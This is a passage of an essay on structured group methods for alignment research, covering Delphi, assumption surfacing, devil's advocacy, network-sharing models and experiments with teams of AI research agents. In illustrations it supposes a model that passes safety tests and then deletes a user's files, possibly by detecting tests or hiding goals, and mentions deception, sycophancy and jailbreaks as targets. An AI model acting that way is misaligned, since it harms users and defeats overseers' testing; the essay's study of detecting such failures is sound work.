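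Like the conventional version, a policy Delphi can have vague questions, and a careless organiser can leave out the people with the most unusual views. It also has no accuracy score, and Rowe and Wright's counts do not apply to it because those experiments tested Delphi as a way to make better judgements. A team can instead judge the exercise by checking whether it produced options that were not on the original list, and whether people on each side accept the summary of their position. Someone must still choose which options to pursue after the exercise has mapped the disagreements.

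## Problem-formulation protocols in experiments and organisations

A policy Delphi can reveal that experts disagree about a solution because they have different problems in mind, but it gives them no procedure for working out what the problem is. Problem-formulation protocols are meant to provide one. Strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST) starts from proposed solutions and works back to the assumptions behind them, while collaborative structured inquiry bars proposals until the group has agreed on what is going wrong and why.

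### Working back from a proposal

Richard Mason, Ian Mitroff and James Emshoff developed SAST in the United States for company planning. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing* divides it into five phases:

1. The organiser forms groups of six to eight people. Members of a group should get on well with one another, but the groups should differ in what they know, and each should favour a different option.
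2. Each group meets separately and lists the assumptions behind its view. One way to begin is to list everyone with a stake in the outcome.
3. The group drops any assumption whose opposite would make no real difference. It rates the rest for importance and certainty and plots them on a chart.
4. The groups meet, and a spokesperson for each presents its chart while the others ask only clarifying questions. Everyone then debates the combined list. Assumptions that all the groups accept become premises, and the groups try to reword the others until they can agree.
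5. Any assumption still in dispute becomes an issue to investigate. The groups record what they know about it and how they will find out more, and hold a final debate when the decision is due.

Suppose some members of the team looking for a model's hidden goals favour the probe, and others want to train a model with a goal the team already knows. The first group assumes that a hidden goal leaves a pattern in the model's activity that a classifier can learn. The second assumes that planted goals resemble goals that arise by accident. Each project would be nearly useless if its assumption were false, so both assumptions stay on the chart. The team can now investigate whether they are true instead of arguing about which project to pursue.

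Kilmann's *Assumptional Analysis* describes a closely related method and pays most attention to assumptions that are important but uncertain. To see why, suppose a plan needs five independent assumptions to be true, and the team is 90% sure of each of the first four but only 50% sure of the fifth. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or 33%. Confirming one of the first four raises this to 36%, while confirming the fifth raises it to 66%. If the fifth is false, checking it saves the team from a plan that would have failed.

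Kilmann also describes a nine-hour workshop in which twenty specialists in organisational change split into three groups by specialty: human resources, organisational development and organisational design. The groups' lists of stakeholders overlapped by about 95%, but their assumptions were very different. Two people from each group then met to combine the results, and noticed that each group had assumed the other two had already done their own work. Alignment researchers could easily make the same mistake. An interpretability group might assume that someone else has worked out which goals are dangerous, while the people working on that question assume that interpretability researchers will find the goals.

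The evidence for SAST consists mostly of stories like this one. Kilmann admits having no conventional scientific results to show that the workshop changed how the specialists think. *On Strategic Assumption-Making* (Mitroff and Emshoff, 1979) illustrates its version of the method with a single real case. According to *A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies* (Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro, 1984), the field studies by Mitroff, Mason and their associates had no control groups, reported no statistics and measured success by the opinions of participants or researchers.

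### Agreeing on symptoms first

In *Microfoundations of Strategic Problem Formulation* (2012), Baer, Dirks and Nickerson designed collaborative structured inquiry for teams whose members differ in what they know, how they think and what they want. These differences give a team more to draw on, but each can narrow its discussion. Members talk mainly about facts they all already know, as in the hidden-profile experiments. They misunderstand one another because their fields use the same words differently. Those with the most at stake push for solutions that benefit them.

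In an earlier draft, Baer and colleagues give the example of a business-school committee that wanted to improve students' analytical skills. The accounting and finance members quickly proposed more accounting and finance courses, and other members responded with solutions of their own. Every solution implies a definition of the problem, so the first person to propose a solution may settle both the definition and the solution for the group.

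The protocol begins with whatever symptom caused concern, such as a fall in profits. In the framing phase, a facilitator asks the team not to discuss causes or solutions. The members use the first steps of the nominal group technique to list other symptoms that accompany the original one, with evidence for each. They discuss each symptom until everyone agrees whether to include it, then agree on the wording of a document that describes them all.

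In the formulation phase, the team repeats the procedure with causes, still without discussing solutions. Each cause that could explain at least one symptom counts as a possible formulation of the problem. Finally, the team sends both documents to people outside the group, who can add symptoms or causes if they have evidence for them.

For an alignment team, the original symptom might be that a model passed its safety tests and then deleted a user's files. The team finds that the model does such things mostly in long tasks and rarely asks for permission when a task is nearly finished. They list three possible causes: the model detects when it is being tested, the tests are too short, or training rewarded the model for finishing tasks regardless of the consequences. A probe for hidden goals might help with the first cause but would do little if the tests are too short.

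Some of the rules fit research less well than business. Baer and colleagues exclude a cause as irrelevant if it would also produce symptoms that are not on the list. A research team should instead look for any of those symptoms that nobody has checked for, because doing so tests the proposed cause. They also require unanimity because a majority vote can lead teams with conflicting interests to compromise too early, but this is risky because it lets one person keep a symptom off the list. The team could keep a separate list of rejected symptoms and who reported each one.

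Baer and colleagues measure success by the number of relevant formulations a team finds, assuming that a longer list is more likely to include the real cause. They mention that several organisations have used the protocol with encouraging preliminary results, but they report no data and say that empirical tests are needed. There is good evidence for some parts of the protocol, especially silent writing. However, they argue that teams need the whole sequence to overcome all the obstacles, and nobody had tested this claim when they published it.

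### Restating the problem

Experiments have tested the simpler idea of restating a problem before solving it. Volkema (1983), in *Problem Formulation in Planning and Design*, studied problem-purpose expansion, in which people broaden a problem by asking what purpose a solution would serve. For example, a researcher who starts with "build a better probe" might ask what the probe is for and arrive at "find out whether this model hides its goals", then "decide whether to release this model". These broader problems can have solutions that don't involve probes.

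The technique seemed to help people generate ideas, particularly when they worked outside their own field. Telling people that problem formulation is important had little measurable effect. This supports the earlier suspicion that giving a group a procedure will achieve much more than announcing a rule. Alignment researchers from other disciplines may also gain more from restating a problem than specialists do.

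Reiter-Palmon and Murugavel (2018), in *The Effect of Problem Construction on Team Process and Creativity*, describe earlier experiments in which individuals who restated a problem in many ways found more creative solutions. They tested this with 65 teams of three students, who had to advise a fellow student overloaded with coursework and activities. Nineteen teams started on a solution immediately. The others first restated the problem as many times as they could, either individually, as a team, or individually and then as a team. These three versions gave similar results, so the researchers combined them.

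Teams that restated the problem produced slightly more original solutions, but the difference accounted for only 3% of the variation and could easily have been chance. The paper reports a p-value of 0.078 from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.16. The solutions did not differ in quality.

The teams that restated the problem were also more satisfied and reported less conflict, although only two of the five differences remain significant in a two-sided test. Neither greater satisfaction nor less conflict shows that they worked better, since people can prefer a less accurate procedure and disagreement can improve a decision. Restating a problem takes a few minutes, so a team may as well do it, but should not expect much from it alone.

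### Trials of structured opposition

Strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST) assumes that people test an assumption best by opposing it. Researchers have tested this premise more thoroughly than the protocol as a whole. In dialectical inquiry, a group develops plans from conflicting assumptions, debates them and combines whatever withstands the debate into a final plan. In devil's advocacy, the group makes one plan, someone criticises it, and the group revises it. Experimenters often compare both methods with consensus groups, which discuss a problem until they agree.

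Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy generally made better decisions than consensus groups. To find out why, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's recommendations with what its average member would have produced alone. Groups that used either method produced significantly better recommendations by this measure. Consensus groups did not, so their discussions had added little.

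In an earlier laboratory study of middle managers, those who used either method of opposition reconsidered their assumptions more but were less willing to accept the group's decision. This may matter to an alignment team that needs everyone's cooperation for a year. The team can reduce the problem by having the critic attack the plan's assumptions, not its author. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), the benefit of disagreement quickly disappears as conflict becomes more intense.

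Researchers disagree about which method is better. The middle managers did equally well with both. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation. The experiment by Chanin and colleagues strongly favoured dialectical inquiry. They divided 94 business students into 24 teams, which ran competing companies in a computer game for three simulated years. Six teams used each method:

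| Method | Teams in the top half of their market | Average return on investment |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical inquiry | 6 of 6 | 16.1% |
| Devil's advocacy | 3 of 6 | 13.8% |
| Nominal group technique | 2 of 6 | 13.6% |
| Delphi | 1 of 6 | 9.4% |

If the method made no difference, all six dialectical teams would finish in the top half only about 1% of the time. But two of the researchers had developed this version of dialectical inquiry, and they warned that six teams per method was a small sample and that the game might be too simple. The Delphi teams also exchanged written plans only once and could not discuss them, so they had little chance to coordinate a company.

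Devil's advocacy is probably the better default for a research team with no real dissenter, because it needs only one plan and a critic, while dialectical inquiry needs at least two complete plans. De Dreu and Weingart also cite Schwenk's 1990 research summary, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. Dialectical inquiry makes more sense when the team already has two camps and would write both plans anyway.

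### Evidence from organisations

Experimenters give laboratory groups a problem, but in organisations somebody has to decide what the problem is, and the answer often depends on who is asked. Baer and colleagues describe a 1958 study by Dearborn and Simon, who gave executives the same information about a company. Among sales executives, 83% named sales as the most important problem, compared with 29% of the other executives.

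Baer and colleagues cite Paul Nutt's 1984 research on organisational decisions as evidence that managers often skip or shorten problem formulation. They also report that Marjorie Lyles examined 33 case histories from large US companies in 1981 and found that 75% of the problems had to be reformulated after managers had begun to solve them.

This could mean that the managers had defined the problem badly, or that they could only define it well after trying something. Case histories make it hard to tell which, because they depend on what managers remember and choose to report. A manager who knows that a project failed will look for a reason and can easily blame a hasty start, but might have called the same start decisive if the project had succeeded.

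Overall failure rates also do not show whether ready-made solutions cause decisions to fail. Rouwette and Franco write in *Engaged Decision Making* that half of organisational decisions fail, and a 1999 article by Nutt makes the same claim in its title. A researcher would at least have to compare decisions that began with a ready-made solution and decisions that did not. Even this comparison could make ready-made solutions look harmful when they have no effect. Suppose half of a company's decisions are urgent, and urgent decisions succeed 40% of the time and the rest 70%, no matter how they begin. If managers start from a ready-made solution in 80% of urgent decisions and 20% of the others, decisions that start from a ready-made solution succeed 46% of the time, while decisions that start from the problem succeed 64% of the time.

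A field study suggests that defining a problem early can itself be a form of premature convergence. *The Hidden Power of Messy Teams* (Cromwell and Harvey, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) describes a study of 579 teams in an innovation competition at a large company. In the first month and again after three or four months, the teams rated how clear their goals were. After seven months, the company checked which projects it had implemented.

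Teams that started with clear goals had about half of their projects implemented. Teams that started with unclear goals had over 80% of their projects implemented if they clarified those goals by the midpoint, but only 25% if they didn't.

One of the clearest teams set out to fix a confusing billing process, which caused 60% of customer complaints. In its pilot, staff overrode prices by hand for major clients. The pilot impressed a panel of managers, but the team had difficulty extending it across the company. One of the least clear teams wanted to make a dangerous task safer for technicians. They took ideas from a retired engineer, a flea market and a television programme about mountaineering, and tested several prototypes. The company fully implemented their solution and later ranked it among the ten best in the competition.

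The 80% figure makes a vague start look safer than it is, because a team cannot know in advance whether it will find a clear problem by the midpoint. If a proportion *q* of vague teams do so, the average success rate for all teams that start vaguely is

0.80*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*).

This exceeds 50% only when *q* is above about 45%. Teams may also report clear goals at the midpoint because their projects are already going well. Implementation is also a limited measure, since a company can implement a bad idea. An AI developer might likewise adopt a safety method because it is convenient.

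*Autonomous inventions, problem formulation, and inventive outcomes* (2025) compares inventions for which research and development teams identified the problem themselves with those for which managers assigned it. Teams that identified their own problems formed simpler pictures of them, and these were associated with less creative inventions. Alignment teams with a lot of freedom may therefore need a formulation procedure as much as teams that are assigned their problems.

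### Learning about a problem by trying to solve it

Both protocols assume that a group can learn a lot about a problem before trying to solve it. Critics reply that on hard design problems, people come to understand the problem and the solution together. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in 1973 that formulating a wicked problem is itself the problem. If so, a group that bans solutions until it has finished formulating the problem may never begin to work on them.

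People sometimes find a solution and the need for it at the same moment, without first analysing a problem. *Identifying Viable "Need–Solution Pairs"* describes how a luggage-company employee named Sadow took the casters off a wardrobe trunk, put them on a large suitcase, added a strap and pulled. In the paper's other example, someone sees a child carrier for a bicycle in a shop window and realises that they could cycle to preschool instead of driving.

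This happens in research too. A team might spend a month discussing how to detect hidden goals without noticing that its members mean different things by "goal". Building a rough probe would reveal the disagreement on the first afternoon, because someone would have to label examples for it. Collaborative structured inquiry would prohibit the probe at this stage, but SAST would let the team propose it and examine the assumptions behind it, so the objection is weaker against SAST.

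But trying a solution teaches people about a problem only if they can see whether it worked. Sadow knew whether the suitcase worked as soon as he pulled it. An alignment team seldom has such a clear test, especially for problems that appear only in more capable models, so it still has to rely partly on analysis and argument.

The objection therefore defeats a rule against trying solutions early, but not one against committing to them early. A group can test rough solutions from the first day, as long as it compares several accounts of the problem before giving most of its time to one. It should also be willing to change its account later. *The creative process of problem framing for innovation* similarly recommends that managers make time to frame the problem at the start of a project and keep revising the framing as they learn more.

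A team with six months could spend the first few days listing symptoms and possible causes. Several members could then each spend two weeks on a small trial that assumes a different cause. Before starting, each would write down which cause the trial assumes and what result would count against that cause, because otherwise almost any result can look like a reason to continue. Someone who did not run the trial should judge the result, since the person who ran it may already be attached to the approach.

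The team also needs a date for choosing. Cromwell and Harvey recommend converging about halfway through a project, which here would be the end of the third month. Their evidence comes from business projects, so an alignment team should choose a later date if its trials take longer to give useful results. If the first trial would need a year of work or an expensive training run, starting it already commits the team, so the team should analyse the problem much more thoroughly beforehand.

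## Models and experiments on how much groups should share

Members of a team comparing several approaches have to decide how much to tell each other about their progress. Teams in the same field face a similar choice about sharing results with one another. Sharing saves teams from repeating each other's work, but it also means one misleading result can change everyone's mind at once.

Suppose the usual method of finding hidden goals works on 50% of models, and a new one works on 55%. A team tries the new method on ten models and drops it if it works on fewer than five. The team has about a 26% chance of dropping the better method. If two other teams follow its verdict, the chance that all three drop the method is also 26%. If each team runs its own test and ignores the others' results, that chance falls to 0.26³, or about 2%.

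Pooling the data helps little. If the three teams combine their 30 trials and apply the same rule, they all drop the better method with probability 0.23. The combined result is slightly more reliable than one team's, but all three teams act on it, so if it is wrong, none of them goes on to discover the mistake.

Working separately also has a drawback. If the new method works only 45% of the time, there is an 87% chance that at least one of three independent teams will continue with it after ten trials, compared with 50% if they all follow one team's test.

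### Zollman's model

The three-team example is only an illustration, in which each team makes one decision. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), used a model in which researchers keep choosing and learning. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had introduced it in 1998. It works as follows:

1. Researchers choose between an established method and a new one. They already know how well the established method works, so using it teaches them nothing about the new one. Each starts with a random belief about how likely the new method is to be better.
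2. Each researcher uses whichever method currently seems better to them.
3. They look at their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
4. They repeat this until everyone uses the established method, or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

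If everyone goes back to the established method, nobody produces any more evidence about the new one, and the community cannot correct its mistake.

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, who think the probability that a new treatment is better is 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two try it. The treatment is in fact better, but each of their experiments has a 40% chance of a result that counts slightly against it. Such a result would have a 60% chance if the treatment were worse, so it multiplies the odds in the treatment's favour by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. Both experiments give this result with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If all four researchers then hear about both, even the most optimistic one's belief falls from 0.66 to 0.46, and nobody tries the treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their belief would have fallen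 to about 0.56, and they would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In a "cycle", each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. A "wheel" is a cycle in which one researcher also exchanges results with everyone. In a "complete" network, everyone sees everyone's results. Groups in a cycle settled on the better method most often and groups in a complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. When Zollman tested every possible network of three to six researchers, groups with fewer links were generally slower but more reliable.

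In Zollman's model, groups with fewer links were more reliable because unlucky results reached fewer people. Zollman compared the most reliable six-person network with the complete one, in which everyone sees everyone else's results. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed methods in the complete network. When only one person was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

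Bala and Goyal showed that adding a "royal family", a few people whose results everyone reads, could mislead an infinitely large community that would otherwise have found the truth. But in Zollman's simulations, the complete network did worse than the wheel even though nobody in it was more prominent than anyone else. Reducing one laboratory's influence would therefore not solve the problem if every team still read every result immediately.

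Researchers studying stomach ulcers made this kind of mistake. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria lived in the human stomach. Most researchers then gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, although Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but could not get his results published. Serious research on the idea resumed only in the late 1970s, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall eventually won a Nobel Prize for showing that it was right. Lykoudis had continued to pursue the idea, but this did little good while nobody else would look at the evidence.

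### When less sharing stops helping

Zollman's result depends on the problem being very hard. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the simulations under a wider range of conditions in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* Zollman had set the methods' success rates at 50% and 50.1%, with each researcher running 1,000 trials per round. At those rates, a researcher's results from one round make the better method look worse nearly half the time. If the better method works 52.5% of the time, this happens in only about 5% of rounds.

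With ten researchers, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as the groups grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle found it every time but took 1,977 rounds.

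Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less sharing helps only when there are few researchers, little data per round and little difference between the methods. They never found the cycle to be less reliable than the complete network, but in most conditions it was slower and no more reliable.

Some alignment questions may well fall in this narrow range. A question may have only three or four teams working on it, each with a handful of AI models, and the rival approaches may score similarly on any test available today. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody has a good idea which real communities resemble which simulation. The simulated researchers in Zollman's model also get results that are right on average. If tests on current AI models mislead about future ones, every team's results may err in the same direction, and sharing less will not correct that.

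Groups can also avoid settling too early without hiding data. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest including researchers who are stubborn or like to explore, or requiring more evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. In the three-team example, the teams could share everything but agree that each will test the new method on 100 models before judging it. The chance that they all drop the better method then falls from 23% to about 4%. Requiring more evidence is probably the better remedy when trials take little compute. If each trial needs a large training run, the teams may be able to run only ten, and then it matters more whether they all act on the same ten.

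### Problems with many possible solutions

The simulated researchers in Zollman's model choose between two methods, while a team designing a training method or a test has thousands of possible designs. Researchers often picture such a problem as a landscape, where each point is a possible solution and its height is the solution's quality. If the landscape has only one hill, a series of small improvements will lead to the top. A "rugged" landscape has many peaks, so the same approach can lead to a low one.

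In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups whose members searched for good solutions and copied better ones from their contacts. As Shore, Bernstein and Lazer recount in *Facts and Figuring* (2015), highly connected groups did better at first because good solutions spread quickly, but less connected groups did better in the end because some members kept exploring after others had settled.

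Experiments with people have given less consistent results. *Mandevillian intelligence* describes a 2008 study by Mason, Jones and Goldstone in which the networks that spread information fastest did best when the landscape had a single peak. Rosenstock and colleagues report that less connected networks seemed to do better on harder searches.

Mason and Watts (2012) got a different result in *Collaborative learning in networks*. They ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem that required both exploring and exploiting. They compared eight networks, and groups did better in those that spread information faster. But in the data science competition described in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, groups in networks that spread information more slowly found better solutions in every trial.

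Part of the explanation may be how people copy each other. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* used simulations to show that either kind of network can perform better. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks do better when people adopt the solution most of their contacts propose, while networks that spread solutions more slowly do better when people copy the most successful person. This makes sense because several people have to adopt a new solution before others will copy it as the majority choice, whereas everyone can copy the most successful person at once. Alignment teams that rush to build on the most impressive recent paper are using the second strategy, so they may benefit more from slower sharing.

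Networks differ in clustering as well as in their number of links. Clustering is the extent to which a person's contacts are also in contact with one another. Shore and colleagues point out that people explored less in more clustered networks in both the 2007 simulation and Mason and Watts's experiments. Someone in a tight cluster hears the same opinion from several people, who may have got it from each other.

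### Sharing facts and sharing theories

Shore and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of clustering on gathering facts from its effect on interpreting them. Groups of 16 people had 25 minutes to work out the attacker, target, place and time of a fictional terrorist attack. Each person could search for new clues once a minute, pass clues to their contacts and look at their contacts' current answers. They earned money for every minute they had a correct answer on record, but did not learn during the game whether an answer was correct.

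The researchers analysed 51 runs with four kinds of network. The first had four tight clusters of four people each, with a few links between clusters. The second had a similar number of links, but some of those within clusters were replaced with shortcuts across the group. The third was a ring, in which each person had two contacts, and the fourth was a clustered hierarchy.

People in tight clusters searched for facts more efficiently because they could see what their neighbours had already found and look for something else. The researchers' estimates for a first run imply that these groups found each fact about 4.0 times, compared with 4.2 times in the groups with shortcuts and 4.8 in the ring.

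Clustering had the opposite effect on theories. The tightly clustered groups proposed about 35 different answers, compared with 41 in the ring and in the groups with shortcuts. People in clustered positions copied their neighbours' answers more often, and the answers they copied were more likely to be wrong.

The tightly clustered groups still earned the most, with the ring earning about 17% less and the groups with shortcuts about 9% less. The ring is a poor comparison because its members had fewer contacts, but members of the groups with shortcuts had about as many as those in the tight clusters. The task probably favoured clustering, since a group with enough clues could work out the answer. Shore and colleagues note that the range of theories did not determine performance here but could be crucial in other problems. Alignment researchers often have the same facts and disagree about what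 they mean, so they may lose more from a narrow range of theories.

The researchers suggest that people share raw data widely but keep their working theories to themselves while they are still gathering information. This closely resembles the advice from hidden-profile experiments to exchange facts before preferences.

Zollman's model seems to contradict this, because the researchers in it share only experimental results and still go wrong. But a clue about the attack remains useful whatever else the group finds, and it doesn't stop anyone from searching, whereas people in Zollman's model stop collecting evidence after a few unlucky results. An alignment team could therefore report immediately that a dataset contains mislabeled examples, since this saves everyone time and is easy to check. It should be more careful about announcing that probes don't work after testing them on three models.

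### Taking breaks from each other

Groups can also vary contact over time. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested this by asking people in groups of three to each find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. They had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds, and learned the length of their route after each one. In some groups, members saw each other's routes after every round. In others, they saw them every third round or never.

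| Contact | Trials in which someone found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route more often than groups with constant contact, and the difference was significant after the researchers adjusted for ability and the difficulty of the maps. The difference in how often groups with intermittent contact and groups with no contact found it could easily be chance. Average routes were clearly worse with no contact, but as good with intermittent contact as with constant contact. Intermittent contact therefore had the main benefits of both other arrangements.

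To explain this, Bernstein and colleagues looked at how often people had 22 or 23 of the best route's 25 legs right while nobody in their group had found it yet. With constant contact, people were in this position in 18.5% of rounds but then improved their route only 2.9% of the time. With intermittent contact, the figures were 10.6% and 8.9%. Constant contact brought more people close to the best route, but they then tended to stop exploring.

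People with the best route in their group also improved more when they saw the others' routes after time apart, even though those routes were longer. A worse route can still contain a good section that the leader has missed, and the other members' routes contained more such sections after time alone. Similarly, an alignment team with the best overall test for hidden goals might find a useful way of choosing prompts in a rival's weaker test, if the rival hasn't already copied the leading test.

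In another version of the experiment, people could reload their own best route with one click. They tried 20% to 30% fewer different routes, and the advantage of intermittent contact disappeared. Groups found the shortest route in 38% to 39% of trials, however much contact they had. The reload button improved the average route, but the results suggest that separating teams will achieve little if each keeps adjusting last year's code. A team that wants variety may need to start some of its experiments from scratch.

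The experiment used groups of strangers who worked for about 14 minutes, and the computer told them exactly how good each route was. Bernstein and colleagues do not expect the same result for problems that need little exploration, or for problems so rugged that parts of one good solution are useless in another. Alignment researchers lack such a clear score, so they may copy a rival's approach because it is popular or well presented.

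### Keeping alternatives long enough

Smaldino and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many apparently different remedies work by maintaining transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for a community to compare them before it reaches agreement. Sparse networks, people who are slow to change their habits, and garbled messages all produce it. Each improves the final solution by delaying agreement, so the group always takes longer. They find exceptions mainly when a problem is simple enough to solve by trial and error or when group members have conflicting incentives.

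Conflicting incentives may be a serious exception for alignment, because companies and research groups compete for money, staff and credit. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Holman and Bruner in which some researchers only want to persuade others of their own view, and well-connected communities did better. If one company publishes flattering results about its own safety method, other teams need to see independent evidence quickly.

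Variety can also last too long. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman found that stubborn researchers could keep a good method from being abandoned after early bad luck, even if everyone shared everything. But when researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree at all. Established researchers who already defend their agendas strongly may therefore need more contact, while new trainees without firm opinions may benefit from time apart.

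How much groups should share also depends on whether they copy or collaborate. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) simulates both copying someone's solution and working with them to find one that neither would have reached alone. Well-connected networks did better than networks that spread solutions more slowly when people mostly collaborated, but worse when people mostly copied. Groups in well-connected networks could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later. In the ten-round simulations, even one round of collaboration before copying was enough for a fully connected group to outperform a group connected in a line. Two alignment teams could therefore design an experiment together early on without both adopting whichever team's method is ahead.

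A field can use these findings to decide when to share results, which is more practical than deciding whether to share them. For example, three teams testing different ways to find hidden goals in models could report safety hazards and errors in shared data immediately, but withhold scores and rankings for two months. They would then exchange all their data, including failures, spend a few days looking for parts worth borrowing, and separate again. Each period apart should be long enough for every team to get an informative result, or they will have little new to exchange. Designers of shared forums for AI research agents can control this timing much more tightly than human teams can.

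Human researchers are harder to separate because, in a field as close-knit as alignment, they often hear about a promising result long before anyone publishes it. A team that withholds a result may also lose credit for it or leave others to waste months on a mistake. When separation is impractical, the teams can share everything and agree in advance on a minimum number of trials for each approach. Funders can support such agreements, for instance by funding competing approaches separately.

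The teams should also agree on when to stop exploring. If powerful systems may arrive within two or three years, as Irving expects, the field does not have time for the hundreds of rounds that some of the sparse networks needed. The teams could set a date to compare their approaches. Most of them would then move to the best one, and a small group would continue with the strongest alternative. That group would keep producing evidence, so the field could return to the alternative if the comparison had been wrong.

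## Experiments with teams of AI research agents

Researchers can use AI agents to test some of these ideas on alignment research itself. An experimenter can give several teams of agents the same problem, change only their instructions or what they can see, and record every idea they try. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 did this, and their results seem to conflict on whether a wide range of ideas helps.

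### Nine agents with vague directions

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied how to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one, which are often wrong. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of chat preferences, and the best method scored 0.23.

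The researchers then gave the problem to teams of nine agents, all copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked in parallel, posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. In one team, each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction. For example, the researchers suggested interpretability tools to one agent and reweighting the training data to another, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The other team received no directions.

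The directed team reached 0.97 after five days. The undirected agents soon converged on a few methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. They improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, although Anthropic reports they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

To measure the range of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each moment:

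H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family *i*. If nine agents work on nine different families, each share is 1/9 and H is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If seven agents work on one family and the other two each have a family of their own, then

H = 7/9 × log₂(9/7) + 2 × 1/9 × log₂ 9 = 0.99 bits.

If all nine work on the same family, H is zero. 2^H is the equivalent number of equally popular families, which is nine in the first case and about two in the second. Simply counting the families would give three in the second case and hide most of the crowding.

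The result depends on how the families are defined, because agents in the same family may be doing quite different things, and agents in different families may share a false assumption.

The experiment also had only one team per condition. The nine agents on a team read one another's findings, so a lucky discovery by one could raise the scores of all the others. The results are therefore closer to two independent observations than to eighteen, and another pair of teams might have shown a smaller difference or none.

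### How much direction to give

While developing the agents, Wen and colleagues found that giving them more structure made them perform worse. One version required the agents to propose ideas, plan, write code, run a small test, run the full training and analyse the results, in that order. Agents that followed this workflow rushed from untested hypotheses into full experiments. Without it, they first designed small experiments to check whether an idea's premise was true.

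In another version, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before the agents started. This also did much worse than vague directions. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few approaches, again including self-training, and further rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas sounded principled but did not work, and an agent committed to one of them kept using computing time on it after the first bad results, when it would otherwise have switched to something else.

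These findings come from development logs, and the researchers did not test them at full scale. They fit the earlier argument that people learn about a hard problem partly by trying to solve it, since a list written beforehand can contain only ideas that already sound plausible. They are not evidence against procedures such as the nominal group technique, which control when people speak and vote but not how they run their experiments.

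A rule that enforces variety can have a similar fault. Wen and colleagues considered evolutionary search, which changes and recombines earlier ideas according to their scores and can be designed to favour neglected approaches. Because the search uses only the scores, it may abandon a whole approach over one badly chosen setting. An agent that reads the training logs can fix the setting and try again.

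### Human ideas as starting points

The second study is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), also published as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The earlier figure that teams made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter of a run comes from this study. Teams of five agents, this time copies of Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to correct ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Each team worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. A team's score was the fraction of the way its best method took the model from its untrained performance to a perfect result, combined across several tests. Before the teams started, four other agents surveyed the literature for them.

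Chen and colleagues report that the range of ideas did not track performance, since it stayed roughly level while the best score kept improving. This is weak evidence, because a team's best score so far can never fall. Comparing teams that explored widely with teams that didn't would be more informative. On three of the failures, the agents kept exploring to the end and closed 40%, 57% and 96% of the gap. On the other seven, they closed between 26% and 82%, but some failures are harder to correct than others, so this comparison is also weak evidence.

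The experiments with human ideas are stronger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 proposals from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. They started one run from each proposal and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a proposal had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two sets of runs performed about equally well.

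Sharing one idea among five agents does not widen a search, so the researchers also tested giving each agent a different idea. They ran three kinds of team seven times each on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. One kind received no human idea, one received a single idea shared by all five agents, and one received five different ideas. The teams with no human idea scored slightly higher than the others, but the differences were within the margin of error.

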